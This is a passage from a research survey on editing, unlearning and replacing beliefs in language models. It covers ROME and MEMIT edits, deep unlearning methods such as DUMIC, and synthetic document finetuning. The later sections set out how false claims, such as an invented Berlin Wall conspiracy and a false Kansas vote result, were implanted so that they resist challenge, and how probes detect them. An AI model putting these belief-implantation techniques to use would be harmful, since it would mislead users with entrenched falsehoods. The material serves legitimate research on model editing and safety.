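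This suggests that edits should also spread to logically unrelated facts with similar gradients, but the evidence for that is weaker. Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation on questions whose answers should not have changed. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports that edits preferentially affect facts with similar embeddings (the model's internal representations of them), whether or not the facts are connected. Its measurements are mixed, though. After 200 scattered ROME edits, the facts most similar to the edited ones were disturbed slightly less than facts with no similarity link to them, though the damage may have been general by then. Similarity is therefore a reasonable guide to which consequences an edit will reach, but not to what else it will disturb.

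### Edits that contradict one another

Correcting a belief system takes several edits, and a later edit may conflict with what an earlier one implied. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested this with pairs of edits in *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023). In one pair, the first edit changes Marie's husband from Pierre to Jacques, and the second changes Jacques's wife from Marie to Maurice. After both edits, a consistent model would no longer name Jacques as Marie's husband.

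ROME's second edit to GPT-J cut the probability of the outdated fact by 94% when both edits in a pair concerned the same subject and relation. It cut the probability by only 0.06% when the second edit contradicted the outdated fact by implication, as with Marie and Jacques. For these implied contradictions, MEMIT raised the probability slightly, while ordinary finetuning cut it by 97%, so the failure comes from the editing method rather than the model.

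Two edits can also conflict only through a third fact. Suppose the first edit changes the language of *Hamlet* to French and the second changes the language Shakespeare wrote in to German, while the model still believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*. By Li and colleagues' standard, the model should then conclude that *Hamlet* is in German. But in their tests, the second edit lowered the probability of the connecting fact, here Shakespeare's authorship, by 81% with ROME and 65% with MEMIT. They count this as damage, and nothing suggests that it came from a process that restores consistency. In AGM terms, though, giving up the authorship would be one legitimate way to resolve the contradiction. Logic alone doesn't favour giving up the French *Hamlet* instead, which the benchmark requires by stipulation.

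### Why the right answer is often undetermined

RippleEdits contains a similar ambiguity. Its example of a fact that should stay the same is Prince's mother, after an edit gives him a sibling, Carminowe. But one of the rules Cohen and colleagues describe for generating questions gives a person the same mother as their sibling, which would make Carminowe's mother Prince's too.

Hase and colleagues argue that such problems run deep, and list 12 open ones. Several concern what an edited model ought to believe in the first place:

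- The right conclusion depends on the model's other beliefs. In a well-known paradox, seeing a green apple is slight evidence that all ravens are black, because it is one more thing that could have been a raven of another colour and wasn't. How much it should count depends on how many unseen things one thinks there are. Researchers rarely check a model's background beliefs before judging its response to an edit.
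- An edit can leave several possibilities open, as with the prime minister who no longer lives at 10 Downing Street.
- The most fundamental edits have the least predictable consequences. If the Moon were made of cheese, did the Apollo astronauts bring back cheese and lie about it?
- A request such as "The Space Needle is in London" comes with no source, evidence or context, all of which people use in deciding what to make of a claim.
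- Restoring coherence takes computation, and nobody has settled how much of it an edit should justify.

Even a clear edit can be hard to score. If a model is edited to treat a new species as a vertebrate, its estimate of whether the animal is venomous should presumably change, but experts could disagree about how much.

Some of these difficulties are smaller if the edit replaces a false belief with a true one. Background beliefs remain a problem, because a model that believes measurements of drift are errors would be reasoning correctly from its own beliefs if it dismissed the new evidence.

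### Comparison with an ideal reasoner

To have an exact standard for judging edits, Hase and colleagues trained a model from scratch on text about an artificial world. They took people, places and relations from Wikidata and generated 204 million tokens (words or word fragments) of simple sentences about 100,000 true facts, with some noise. Some facts made others likely, so where someone studied, for instance, affected their probable occupation. The model, which had 83 million weights, learned more than 90% of the true facts.

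They also fitted a Bayesian model, which updates probabilities by the standard rules, to the same sentences. If the sentences give N answers for a person's place of study, n of them name a particular university, and V answers are possible, then

P(university) = (1 + n) / (V + N)

An edit adds a new sentence with a large weight, often enough to bring its probability to at least 0.95. The probability of an occupation is then an average over universities:

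P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | university) × P(university)

As an invented example, suppose an edit to where a person studied gives the new university a probability of 0.95 and leaves 0.05 for the old one. If 80% of the new university's alumni are politicians, compared with 10% of the old one's, the probability that the person is a politician is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.765.

Hase and colleagues edited the language model by finetuning a small set of added weights. The results below cover the edits that should have changed the most likely answer to a dependent question, such as the person's occupation.

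| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the Bayesian answer, edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| Agreement with the Bayesian answer, dependent fact | 97% | 1% |
| Average error in probability, dependent fact | 0.34 | 0.59 |

The edits changed the facts they targeted but almost never changed the facts that depended on them. The model also failed simple logical checks. After accepting a new fact, it didn't reliably accept the statement that the fact was true.

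The model was tiny by current standards and, as Hase and colleagues acknowledge, lacked some basic logical abilities, so the 1% figure can't be used to predict how a modern model would do. The standard is also open to question, because the Bayesian model infers a person's occupation entirely from where they studied, while the language model had read many sentences stating the occupation outright and may have learned it as a separate fact. In AGM terms, the occupation may have belonged to the language model's belief base, in which case the edit gave the model a reason to doubt the occupation but didn't remove its grounds for believing it.

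### Consequences tested without reasons

The other benchmarks have the same problem. Hase and colleagues point out that almost all evaluations of editing replace true answers with false ones. Everything else the model knows about the subject still supports the true answer, so a capable model is right to reason its way back to it. A low score may mean that the model can't work out what follows from the edit, or that it has good reasons to reject the edit. The reversals that Gao and colleagues observed are still informative about false belief systems, because the same kind of reasoning would restore b from c and the fossils.

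High scores are harder to interpret. Suppose an editor replaces a model's belief in land bridges with belief in a single landmass. The model could then correctly answer every question about the width of the Atlantic and how animals reached Africa, yet still believe c. If RippleEdits' rules didn't list c among the beliefs that ought to change, the test would count c as a fact to preserve, and a method would score higher for leaving it alone. MQuAKE includes cases with up to four edits, but the researchers supply all of them, and the edited facts are links in a chain rather than reasons for one another.

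These benchmarks also leave little room for a belief that has lost its justification, because their questions generally expect either a new answer or the old one. If the geology model believed d only because of c, removing c should leave it with no settled view on whether the measurements were wrong. "Unknown" would then be the correct answer, but Cohen and colleagues classed such answers as failures.

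## Removing the beliefs from which an edited belief can be inferred

RippleEdits and MQuAKE test the consequences of an edited fact. To keep a removed belief from returning, an editor also has to consider the beliefs that imply it. In the geology example, the model can infer b (the sunken land bridges) again unless it also loses c (the continents have never moved) or f (the matching fossils). Researchers use the term deep unlearning for removing a fact and enough of its supports that the model can't infer it again. Superficial unlearning removes only the target fact. Researchers usually do this work to get private or copyrighted information out of a model, so the facts they remove are generally true.

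### What deep unlearning requires

The definition dates from 2024, when it appeared with EDU-RELAT, a dataset for testing it. Let K be the facts a model holds, R the rules of inference, and Ω(K, R) the deductive closure, which contains everything that follows from K by applying the rules as many times as necessary. If an unlearning method removes a set of facts U, it has deeply unlearned the target k when

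k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

Here K \ U is what the model retains. The condition is essentially AGM's success postulate for a belief base, with a fixed list of rules in place of classical logic. A minimal deep unlearning set is a U that meets the condition but would no longer meet it if the model regained any one fact in U.

Most targets have more than one such set. For b they are {b, c} and {b, f}, and for c they are {c, b} and {c, s, d}. These are the same cuts that kernel contraction gave. The definition doesn't rank these cuts, so deleting b along with the true belief about fossils counts as full success. For more than half the targets in EDU-RELAT, a search found between 6 and 17 minimal sets, and a single target could require removing more than ten facts.

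Two measures describe partial success. Recall compares the removed facts with whichever minimal set U* they come closest to covering:

Recall = max |U ∩ U*| / |U*|

Accuracy is the share of beliefs outside that set that the model retains. Suppose a method aimed at c removes c and s, and also r (the instrument readings) by accident. It removes half of {c, b} and two thirds of {c, s, d}, so its recall is the larger share, 0.67. Of the three beliefs outside {c, s, d}, it keeps b and f but loses r, so its accuracy is also 0.67.

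Both numbers make the result look better than it is. The model still has b and d, which imply c, so the removal has failed. It fails whenever recall is below 1. The accuracy figure also counts keeping b as correct, although b is false.

### The first test

EDU-RELAT describes 100 fictitious people through 400 family relations and 300 biographical facts, such as birthplaces and jobs. Its 48 rules connect the family relations, so that a model might infer who someone's brother is from facts about their parents. The experimenters trained four models on these facts and then tried to remove 55 family relations, one at a time, with four methods:

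- Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, changing the weights to make the target text less likely.
- Negative preference optimization (NPO) also makes the target less likely, but measures this against the original model, which restrains the changes.
- The task vector method trains a copy of the model until it overfits the target, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original.
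- Who's Harry Potter, named after its first use, also trains such a copy, and lowers the probability of any word the copy favours more than the original does.

No method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy with any of the models. Among results with recall of at least 0.8, the best average accuracy was 0.77, for gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B, so the model lost over 20% of the facts it should have kept when one fact was removed thoroughly. Gradient ascent could remove the target fact alone with little loss of other facts. The extra damage was mostly to facts about other family relations. In the two Llama models, accuracy on these was about 0.6 when recall was high, while accuracy on biographical facts stayed above 0.8.

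These results are dated. The oldest model tested was GPT-2 XL and the newest was Llama 3 8B, and the larger models already did better than the smaller ones. The methods also received only the target belief, not the beliefs that supported it. When they did remove supporting beliefs, they did so by damaging the model more broadly.

### Supports that only make a fact likely

Much real knowledge, unlike family relations, doesn't follow strict rules. After the fact of who runs a company is removed from a model, the model might still contain facts about who attends the company's board meetings and signs its executive decisions, which make the answer likely but not certain. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, therefore replaced the fixed rules with a judge that estimates how strongly the remaining facts support the target.

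They chose 200 target facts that each model already knew, all from YAGO3-10, a database built largely from Wikipedia and Wikidata. For each target, they started with its subject and asked the model whether candidate facts were true, allowing it to answer "yes", "no" or "unknown". They kept the facts that the model confirmed with enough confidence, then asked about the things those facts mentioned, for up to three steps. Another language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, then rated from 0 to 5 how well someone could infer the target from the collected facts alone. The forgetting score is the average proportional fall in this rating after unlearning.

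Counting the supporting beliefs lowered the measured forgetting by at least 20% in most settings, and by more than 30% in over half of them. With one method on Qwen2.5 7B, the score fell from 0.715 to 0.516. In one case, unlearning had made a model much less certain that the architects B+H created Brookfield Place in Toronto. But it retained the beliefs that B+H is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. The judge counted these as enough to infer that B+H created the building. That inference is only a reasonable guess, since an owner's buildings can have many architects, but an inquisitive user could make the same guess.

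The judge is fairly reliable, as its ratings on 50 targets correlated strongly with those of three PhD students. It tended to give higher ratings than the students when there were 50 to 100 facts to read, partly because the students missed some connections. Wei and colleagues also found that facts the model held with low confidence could contribute to an inference, so an editor who looked only for facts held with high confidence would miss some of the facts that support a belief.

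### Why keeping nearby facts keeps the supports

The facts that support a target fact are usually about the same people and things. Wei and colleagues found that when a method left at least 80% of a model's answers about neighbouring facts unchanged, the supporting facts also tended to survive, and the target remained easier to infer. When a method removed the supporting facts, it often removed neighbouring facts too.

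Their own figures show large exceptions to this tendency. It holds well for Qwen2.5, but in Llama 3 8B one version of NPO removed 94% of the supporting facts, left 94% of neighbouring answers unchanged, and reduced the target's inferability by 59%. Some of that success may come from the way the test works. The supporting facts are by definition ones to which the model first answered "yes", whereas its original answers about the neighbours could be "yes", "no" or "unknown". Training that merely made the model reluctant to say "yes" would remove many supporting facts and leave every "no" in place.

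A newer method seems to avoid the trade-off altogether. NEDS, which Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) present in *GONE*, combines NPO on the target with further training on ten neighbouring facts, so that the model keeps them. These are some of their scores for Llama 3 8B on facts from Wikidata, where a higher forgetting score means that the model's answers have less wording in common with the correct ones:

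| Method | Forgetting, direct question | Forgetting, multi-step question | Retention of other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.074 | 0.112 | 0.728 |
| NPO | 0.635 | 0.406 | 0.938 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.487 | 0.348 | 0.514 |
| WISE | 0.324 | 0.229 | 0.591 |
| NEDS | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.698 |

The two editing methods left many target facts recoverable and disturbed others that should have stayed. NEDS scored perfectly on both kinds of question and left other facts almost unaffected, though it scored only 0.725 on questions that asked for the fact in reverse. The test creates little conflict between forgetting and retention, because Dahal and colleagues chose facts for the retention score only if no chain of up to three steps led from them to the target. This excludes most of the facts that could support the target. They acknowledge that when targets and retained facts aren't separated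 in this way, NEDS damages neighbouring facts when it removes the target. The retention score is also imperfect, since it rose after unlearning with NPO, which is very unlikely to have made the model remember more than it did before.

Removing a false belief system unavoidably conflicts with preserving knowledge of the evidence, because the beliefs and the evidence are about the same things. For example, making a model forget its beliefs about land bridges but remember which fossils lie on which continents requires removing one explanation of those fossils while keeping everything else it knows about them.

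### Reaching a fact indirectly

A multi-step question can miss a fact that the model would still use in another kind of reasoning. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six forms of inference, using questions that require a single fact, such as that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, without stating it. A chained question might ask on which continent he held citizenship. Other questions require the model to reason backwards from a consequence that turns out to be false, or to eliminate alternatives until one remains. The other three forms apply a general rule to a case, use another name for the same thing, or combine several conditions.

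They measured forgetting as the percentage by which accuracy fell, relative to the original model:

| Method and model | Direct question | Chain | Denied consequence | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, Llama 3.1 8B | 72.0 | 82.8 | 88.6 | 33.3 |
| Task vector, Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 | 63.5 | 27.6 | 34.9 |
| PALU, Qwen3 14B | 80.4 | 67.4 | −0.9 | 79.8 |
| NPO, Qwen3 32B | 58.9 | 65.9 | 41.8 | 15.9 |

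PALU, a 2026 method that concentrates on the first words of an answer, removed most of the model's ability to answer directly but had no effect when the model had to reason from a denied consequence. No form of question was always the hardest to suppress, so using only chains in a test could have overrated some methods and underrated others. Elimination questions may also be easier to guess because they narrow the possible answers.

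These questions use the removed fact as an intermediate step, so a correct answer suggests that the fact is still somewhere in the model. It doesn't show whether the fact was never removed or the model inferred it again from the beliefs that support it. The difference matters to anyone editing the model, because the first problem requires a better removal method and the second requires removing more of the supporting beliefs.

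### Finding and cutting the supports

There is some direct evidence that removing more of the related beliefs helps. According to *UIPE* (2025), after gradient ascent on the target had stopped making progress, also removing related knowledge helped the model forget the target. The model's general performance fell slightly.

The most systematic attempt to draw up such a list is DUMIC (Deep Unlearning via Minimum Inferential Cuts), a three-stage method from *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026).

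The first stage searches for chains of facts that lead from the target's subject to its object. If the target is that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, one chain runs from Ron to his father Arthur and from Arthur to Ginny. The search starts by prompting the model for facts about Ron, then does the same for each person or thing named in the answers, checking each time that the model can state how the new name is related to the previous one. Because the answers may leave out facts the model has learned, the search also uses a tool called the Jacobian lens to read more names from the model's middle layers.

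Next, a second language model checks whether the facts in each chain together support the target, since a chain can connect two people without showing that they are siblings. This stage also discards chains containing facts that the model being edited doesn't hold with enough confidence.

The last stage weights each supporting fact by the model's confidence in it, then finds the set of facts with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every chain of inference to the target. This is the minimum cut problem, a standard one in graph theory that computers can solve quickly. An existing unlearning method then removes those facts along with the target.

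DUMIC is very close to kernel contraction. Each verified chain corresponds to a kernel, and the minimum cut corresponds to the incision function. The two methods differ when the supports for a belief don't form a chain. For example, the beliefs c and f together imply b, but neither is a link on a path from one named thing to another, so DUMIC's search would probably not find them. Finding a minimum cut is also much harder for kernels of arbitrary shape than for paths in a graph.

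Wang and colleagues tested DUMIC on Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 27B, two open models from 2026, using facts from the Harry Potter novels. For each model, they targeted the 100 known facts with the most supporting chains. They compared removing the targets alone (100 facts on Qwen), the targets with every support the search had found (616), and the targets with the minimum cut (236). The results below are for NPO-GDR, a version of NPO that also trains on facts the model should keep.

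| Model | Facts to remove | Forgetting | Nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets only | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.778 |
| | Targets and all supports | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.662 |
| | Targets and minimum cut | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.744 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Targets only | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.880 |
| | Targets and all supports | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.882 |
| | Targets and minimum cut | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.886 |

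On Qwen, the minimum cut achieved most of the forgetting with only a small loss of nearby facts. On Gemma, removing all the supports severely damaged the model's knowledge of the novels, and with two other methods, gradient ascent and plain NPO, it reduced both retention of nearby facts and the reasoning score to zero. The minimum cut avoided this collapse but left many supports in place. One reason may be that the search missed more chains on Gemma. It found 1,376 valid chains there, about half as many as a search of a reference database built from the books, and 2,618 on Qwen, about four fifths as many as the reference search.

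The forgetting score measures only how far the supporting chains have broken or weakened. A chain counts as broken if the model gets any of its facts wrong. Otherwise, the score depends on how much confidence the model has lost in the chain's weakest fact. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the model could still infer the target. It needs only one intact chain to do so, and the score of 0.583 is an average over all the chains, so the model can probably still infer many targets.

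Part of the improvement also came from longer training. Expanding the set of targets to the same 236 examples on Qwen, without adding supports, raised NPO-GDR's forgetting score from 0.555 to 0.716. Choosing the right supports accounts for the rest of the rise to 0.883, about half of the total. Across the five methods tested, DUMIC's forgetting score was 0.033 to 0.167 higher than the expanded set's, but its nearby retention was lower every time.

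The method became less effective as the number of targets grew. On Qwen, forgetting averaged 0.99 with 50 targets, 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200. For one method, SimNPO, it fell from nearly 1 to 0.49. The targets were ordered by how many chains supported them, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the search may therefore have covered the later ones less well. The decline is discouraging for anyone hoping to remove a large theory, which could easily contain more than 200 claims.

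### Confident beliefs cost more to cut

DUMIC uses confidence as a sign of how much the model would lose if it gave up a fact. This is sensible when the model's confident beliefs are mostly true. The approach resembles entrenchment in AGM theory because the more firmly held belief survives in both, although confidence and entrenchment are different.

In a false belief system, the same rule would protect the wrong beliefs. Suppose someone adapted DUMIC to the geology example and used it to remove b. To stop the model from inferring b again, DUMIC would have to cut c or f. If the model has a confidence of 0.95 in c and 0.80 in f, DUMIC would cut f, because the model is less confident in it. The model would lose a true fact about fossils and keep its central error, along with s (the shrinking Earth) and d (the dismissal of the measurements). This is an inference from how DUMIC chooses what to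 cut, since Wang and colleagues did not test the method on false beliefs.

The minimum cut method also works with other weights. An editor who knew which supports were false could give them zero weight and give true ones a high weight. The minimum cut would then remove c to keep b from being inferred again. But the editor would have to judge whether each support is true, and couldn't rely on the model's own confidence to do this.

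### Family trees and theories

Because these tests remove true facts, they count every lost support as damage. In the geology example, c, s and d are false, so removing them would be an improvement. The trade-off between forgetting and retention might therefore be milder for a false belief system than the figures for Gemma suggest. True neighbours are still at risk, because a method that doesn't distinguish false supports from true ones could easily remove beliefs about the fossils or the Bering land bridge as well.

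The inferences are also simpler than those in a scientific theory. In EDU-RELAT, a rule either applies or it doesn't. DUMIC allows any inference that its judge accepts, but its targets are relations between characters in a story. Dahal and colleagues note that their benchmark leaves out more complex reasoning that combines facts from different fields. Geologists' reasons for believing in fixed continents came from fossils, the physics of a cooling planet and doubts about instruments, and none was decisive alone.

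More importantly, a theory explains things. A model that forgets that two characters are siblings has a gap in a family tree and no particular reason to fill it. Forgetting both b and c, however, leaves the matching fossils unexplained, and coherentism predicts that the old belief will return under that condition. By the formal definition, b has been successfully removed, because none of the example's four rules leads from f alone to b. But a capable model asked about the fossils could still propose a sunken land bridge, or that the continents had moved. The tests of deep unlearning don't distinguish between these answers, because they measure only what the model has lost.

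## Replacing a whole account by training on synthetic documents

An editor could teach the geology model a complete alternative in which the continents move, which would also explain the matching fossils. One way to do this is synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which trains a model on thousands of machine-generated documents, all written as if a chosen account of the world were true. The most thorough test of SDF, by Slocum and colleagues, also compares it directly with single-fact editing.

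### From one account to 40,000 documents

The editor starts with what Slocum and colleagues call a universe context, a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true, including background, evidence and consequences. One false claim they used is that traders unconsciously favour prices that match Fibonacci ratios. Its universe context names the researcher who discovered this in 2018 and describes an analysis of 14 million trades that confirmed it, brain scans that explain it, and a hedge fund that used it to improve its predictions by 23%.

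For the geology model, the account could state that South America and Africa were once a single landmass, that this is why their fossils match, that colliding continents raised mountains, and that the instruments are right. It would contradict all four false beliefs, b, c, s and d. A full account can also specify consequences that a bare edit leaves open. For example, if gravity weakened with the cube of distance, the length of a year might change, or something else might keep it the same, and the account can state which.

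A language model then turns the account into documents by listing document types, such as news articles and textbooks, generating ideas for specific documents of each type, writing them, and revising them after a critique. For each claim, Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens, which cost roughly $80.

Finally, the editor trains an existing chat model to predict the text of these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The editor puts the same tag at the start of each synthetic document but doesn't train the model to predict the tag. Without the tag and the web pages, the model tends to mention the new claim when answering unrelated questions.

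### Twenty-four false claims

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 claims, generally one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. They grouped the claims by how badly each conflicted with what the model already knew. The cutoff in the table is the date the model's training text ends.

| Class | Claims | Example | Conflict with the model's knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Newton found that gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Contradicts basic science or history |
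| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete absorbs methane from the air and seals its own cracks | Sounds plausible until examined |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down an offer from LIV Golf in 2022 | Contradicts reports of recent events |
| After the cutoff | 5 | The Syrian government crushed an uprising in December 2024 | None, because the training text ends earlier |

One of the egregious claims is a conspiracy theory that Western intelligence agencies made up the Berlin Wall, and that a real wall went up only in late 1989 to support the lie.

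The tests of generality included tasks in which the claim mattered only indirectly, questions about its consequences, and requests for rough numerical estimates that depended on it. Another model judged whether each response better fitted the false account or the true one, and ambiguous responses were excluded. SDF did well on all three, though less well on tasks involving egregious claims. After training on the Fibonacci account, the model built the ratios into a trading program it had been asked to debug. It also cited the theory when estimating how much universities earn from psychology and finance courses.

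The documents were all in English, but the model's beliefs were just as strong when it was questioned in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean. By contrast, Qin and colleagues found that ROME and MEMIT edits rarely carried over between English and Chinese.

### Beliefs under challenge

To test robustness, Slocum and colleagues told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns. Most of the SDF beliefs survived, except for some of the egregious ones. For comparison, they put the claim in the prompt instead, using the most effective of 20 prompts written to be as convincing as possible. The model often used the claim, but tended to abandon it when challenged.

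In one debate, the model used one false claim to defend another, which resembles how a false belief system resists correction. In 2022, Kansas voters rejected a constitutional amendment that would have removed abortion protections, but the training documents said it had passed by 52% to 48%. When the opponent argued that such a narrow result couldn't have led to an immediate ban, the model pointed to high turnout in rural counties, another invented detail from the same account. When researchers showed that an implanted belief contradicted other facts about the world, models often gave vague replies about needing "a nuanced understanding" and kept the belief.

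Egregious beliefs were less consistent. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six of the claims in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. None of their four ways of extending its reasoning consistently weakened the beliefs, and the model changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. AlphaEdit's edits were much more fragile when Gao and colleagues tested them on the same model, although that test used different facts and questions. Slocum and colleagues suggest that reasoning training may not yet teach models to question their own deeply held beliefs, so future models could behave differently. Across open models with 1 to 72 billion weights,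 the larger ones believed the implanted claims at least as strongly as the smaller ones.

A model might also defend a claim because it has learned to pretend that the claim is true. To check this, researchers told an unmodified model to pretend that a false claim was true, then asked it questions where a false answer would cause real harm. It often stopped pretending, whereas SDF models were much more likely to keep their subtle and before-cutoff beliefs.

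### Evidence from inside the model

Slocum and colleagues trained probes on ordinary true and false statements, then applied them to the implanted claims. The probes generally classed the implanted version as true and the original as false, except for the most egregious claims. This suggests that SDF changed the old belief as well as adding a new one. But the probe results are weak evidence of lasting belief, because they were similar for claims stated in a prompt, which models abandoned under pressure.

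In a stricter test, researchers looked for any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 subjects that they left untrained, then trained each probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. Including implanted truths made it harder for a probe to succeed just by recognising synthetic training. The probes still detected most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events shortly before it.

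The probes may have detected a difference even if the model believed the synthetic documents. Those documents used words such as "surprising" much more often than normal web pages do, and the probes may have picked up on that. But some of the activity the probes relied on also appears when a model considers hypothetical scenarios, so the model may have treated the documents' claims as hypothetical.

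The probability that the original model gave to a false claim, when choosing between it and the true version, also helped predict whether SDF would work. This probability explained about 60% of the variation in most of the later results. The model's ratings of the claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 were less predictive.

### The same account, one sentence at a time

The AlphaEdit comparison is the closest any of this work comes to testing single-fact editing on a belief system. Slocum and colleagues turned every clause of the universe context into a separate factual sentence, rewrote each as a subject, an old object and a new object, and gave AlphaEdit the full set, so the edits covered the supporting claims and consequences as well as the central claim.

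AlphaEdit did poorly on generality and robustness. It often implanted one aspect or consequence of an account without producing a coherent belief. One model was edited with the claim that the Kansas amendment had passed, but when the prompt warned that some of its training was false, it answered that the amendment had been defeated. Another model, edited with the Fibonacci account, gave ordinary advice about finance courses and never mentioned the theory. Adding more rewrites of each sentence did not consistently improve the results.

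Part of the problem is the format. A sentence such as "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" doesn't identify the amendment, so the model can't connect it with the other edits. Adding the missing context causes a different problem. The key that AlphaEdit computes for the subject also reflects everything earlier in the sentence, so after a long introduction, the edit attaches the new object to a mixture of the subject and the words before it. Slocum and colleagues had the most success with short subjects and objects placed close together, but this still wasn't enough.

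This result is discouraging for the idea of correcting a belief system by listing all its parts and editing them together. AlphaEdit was given such a list and still failed, so an editor who knew every belief in the old geology would face the same difficulty. But the comparison covers only one editing method, and SDF trained on far more text. CODE and the method of Gao and colleagues, which also train on stories, might do better than AlphaEdit, but the comparison didn't include them.

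### What the documents need

Variety in the training documents matters most for getting a model to use a belief widely. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of the universe context. These worked about as well as more varied documents on direct questions, but much less well on tasks and estimates that depended on the belief indirectly. An editor who checked only direct questions could easily miss the difference.

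Belief usually appeared with 2,000 to 10,000 documents, but belief in egregious claims kept increasing with more. One such claim was that programmers commonly write "ignore below" comments that reviewers then skip. For the same amount of training, belief in this claim was 80% when the model saw 40,000 different documents and 50% when it saw 2,000 documents repeatedly.

It also helped if the documents agreed with the universe context and stated its claims directly. Realism mattered much less. Replacing invented experts with famous ones, or removing them altogether, had no strong effect. Even starting each document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false reduced belief only in egregious claims. However, when the model was trained on conversations in which it was instructed to pretend that a claim was true, it no longer believed the claim once the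 instructions were removed.

These results suggest that SDF doesn't change a model's beliefs the way evidence should. It works even though the documents are not independent sources, so it can teach a model a true account without proving it. But the true account would also gain little from having better sources than the false one.

### Supplying a belief through the prompt

SDF needs a new round of training for every account. To avoid this, Sutradhar and Roger trained a model to believe whatever its prompt stated. They used roughly 10,000 claims across 31 fields, with 200 to 500 documents for each.

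Much of the improvement came from the first 100 training claims. On simple questions, they raised belief in new claims from 9% to 65%, counting only answers that didn't cite the prompt as the source. The full set raised it to 86%, with each further tenfold increase in training claims adding about 10 points. The same generator produced the training and test claims, and the rates were lower on two public datasets.

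For most kinds of claim, the model came close to ordinary SDF on questions about consequences and on numerical estimates. In practical tasks, it cited the prompt far more often. It also did worse when a user asked if it was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for not citing the prompt improved its results under this pressure, but not to the level of SDF. Because the reward used much the same measure as the evaluation, some of the gain may reflect a change in the model's answers rather than its beliefs.

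An editor could use this method to give the geology model a true belief without retraining it each time. However, the old theory would still be in the weights, and the new belief would be weakest when someone argued for that theory. Sutradhar and Roger tested single claims, so it is unknown whether the method can sustain a whole account. The method had one advantage over ordinary SDF, which left the model less able to distinguish real things from invented ones.

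### How far a new view spreads

Correcting a theory should also change the opinions and decisions that depended on it. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, compared two ways of changing a model's views. The first was to train it on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative beliefs. This changed its answers to direct political questions more than its answers to more distant ones, but it also affected its behaviour on a task that measured gender bias.

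The second was SDF, using documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses. The documents changed the sentiment of answers to directly related questions, but had no effect on answers to loosely related questions or on behaviour in other tasks. This seems to conflict with Slocum and colleagues' results. The reason may be that the tasks in their study depended closely on the claims. For example, a model's belief about baking temperatures determines how it programs an oven. Facts about factory farming imply a course of action only in combination with values, which the documents may not have changed.

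The effects of some training spread much further. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), training on pseudo-scientific material about food made models more credulous about many other subjects. On a scale from scientific to credulous, answers about health moved by 0.88, answers about history and archaeology by 0.87, and answers about financial decisions by 0.58. Models trained on the scientific counterpart moved by only 0.03 to 0.32, perhaps because they were fairly scientific to begin with. A set of false beliefs could therefore come with a general change in how a model judges evidence, and correcting the individual claims might leave that change in place.

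But training can change a model's distant opinions in ways that don't follow from the training's content. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one model to prefer coastal American teams and another to prefer Southern ones, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both moved well away from the original model's political views, but usually in similar ways and with no clear political direction. Since narrow training can evidently change unrelated opinions, an experiment on correcting a theory would need a comparison model trained on something else.

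### Putting true beliefs back

Most of these experiments implant false beliefs in models that start with true ones. Correcting a false belief system is the reverse task, and it could be easier or harder depending on where the false beliefs came from.

If someone had added the old geology to a modern model, the true account would have the advantage of agreeing with most of the model's other knowledge. A model trained only on pre-1914 text is a harder case. Slocum and colleagues classify a claim's plausibility relative to what the model already believes, so moving continents might be an egregious claim for this model, and SDF is least reliable with egregious claims. However, moving continents would explain fossils the model already knows about, unlike an inverse cube law of gravity, which explains nothing. According to coherentism, that should help, but the SDF experiments didn't separate a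 claim's plausibility from how much it explains.

Slocum and colleagues gave models with SDF-implanted beliefs a simulated research task in which a web search returned the complete true account. This reduced belief in the false claim substantially, and much more than pointing out contradictions did. But the unmodified model was also strongly influenced when the search returned the false account, so models may defer to any detailed source. The correction also appeared only in the context and did not change the weights.

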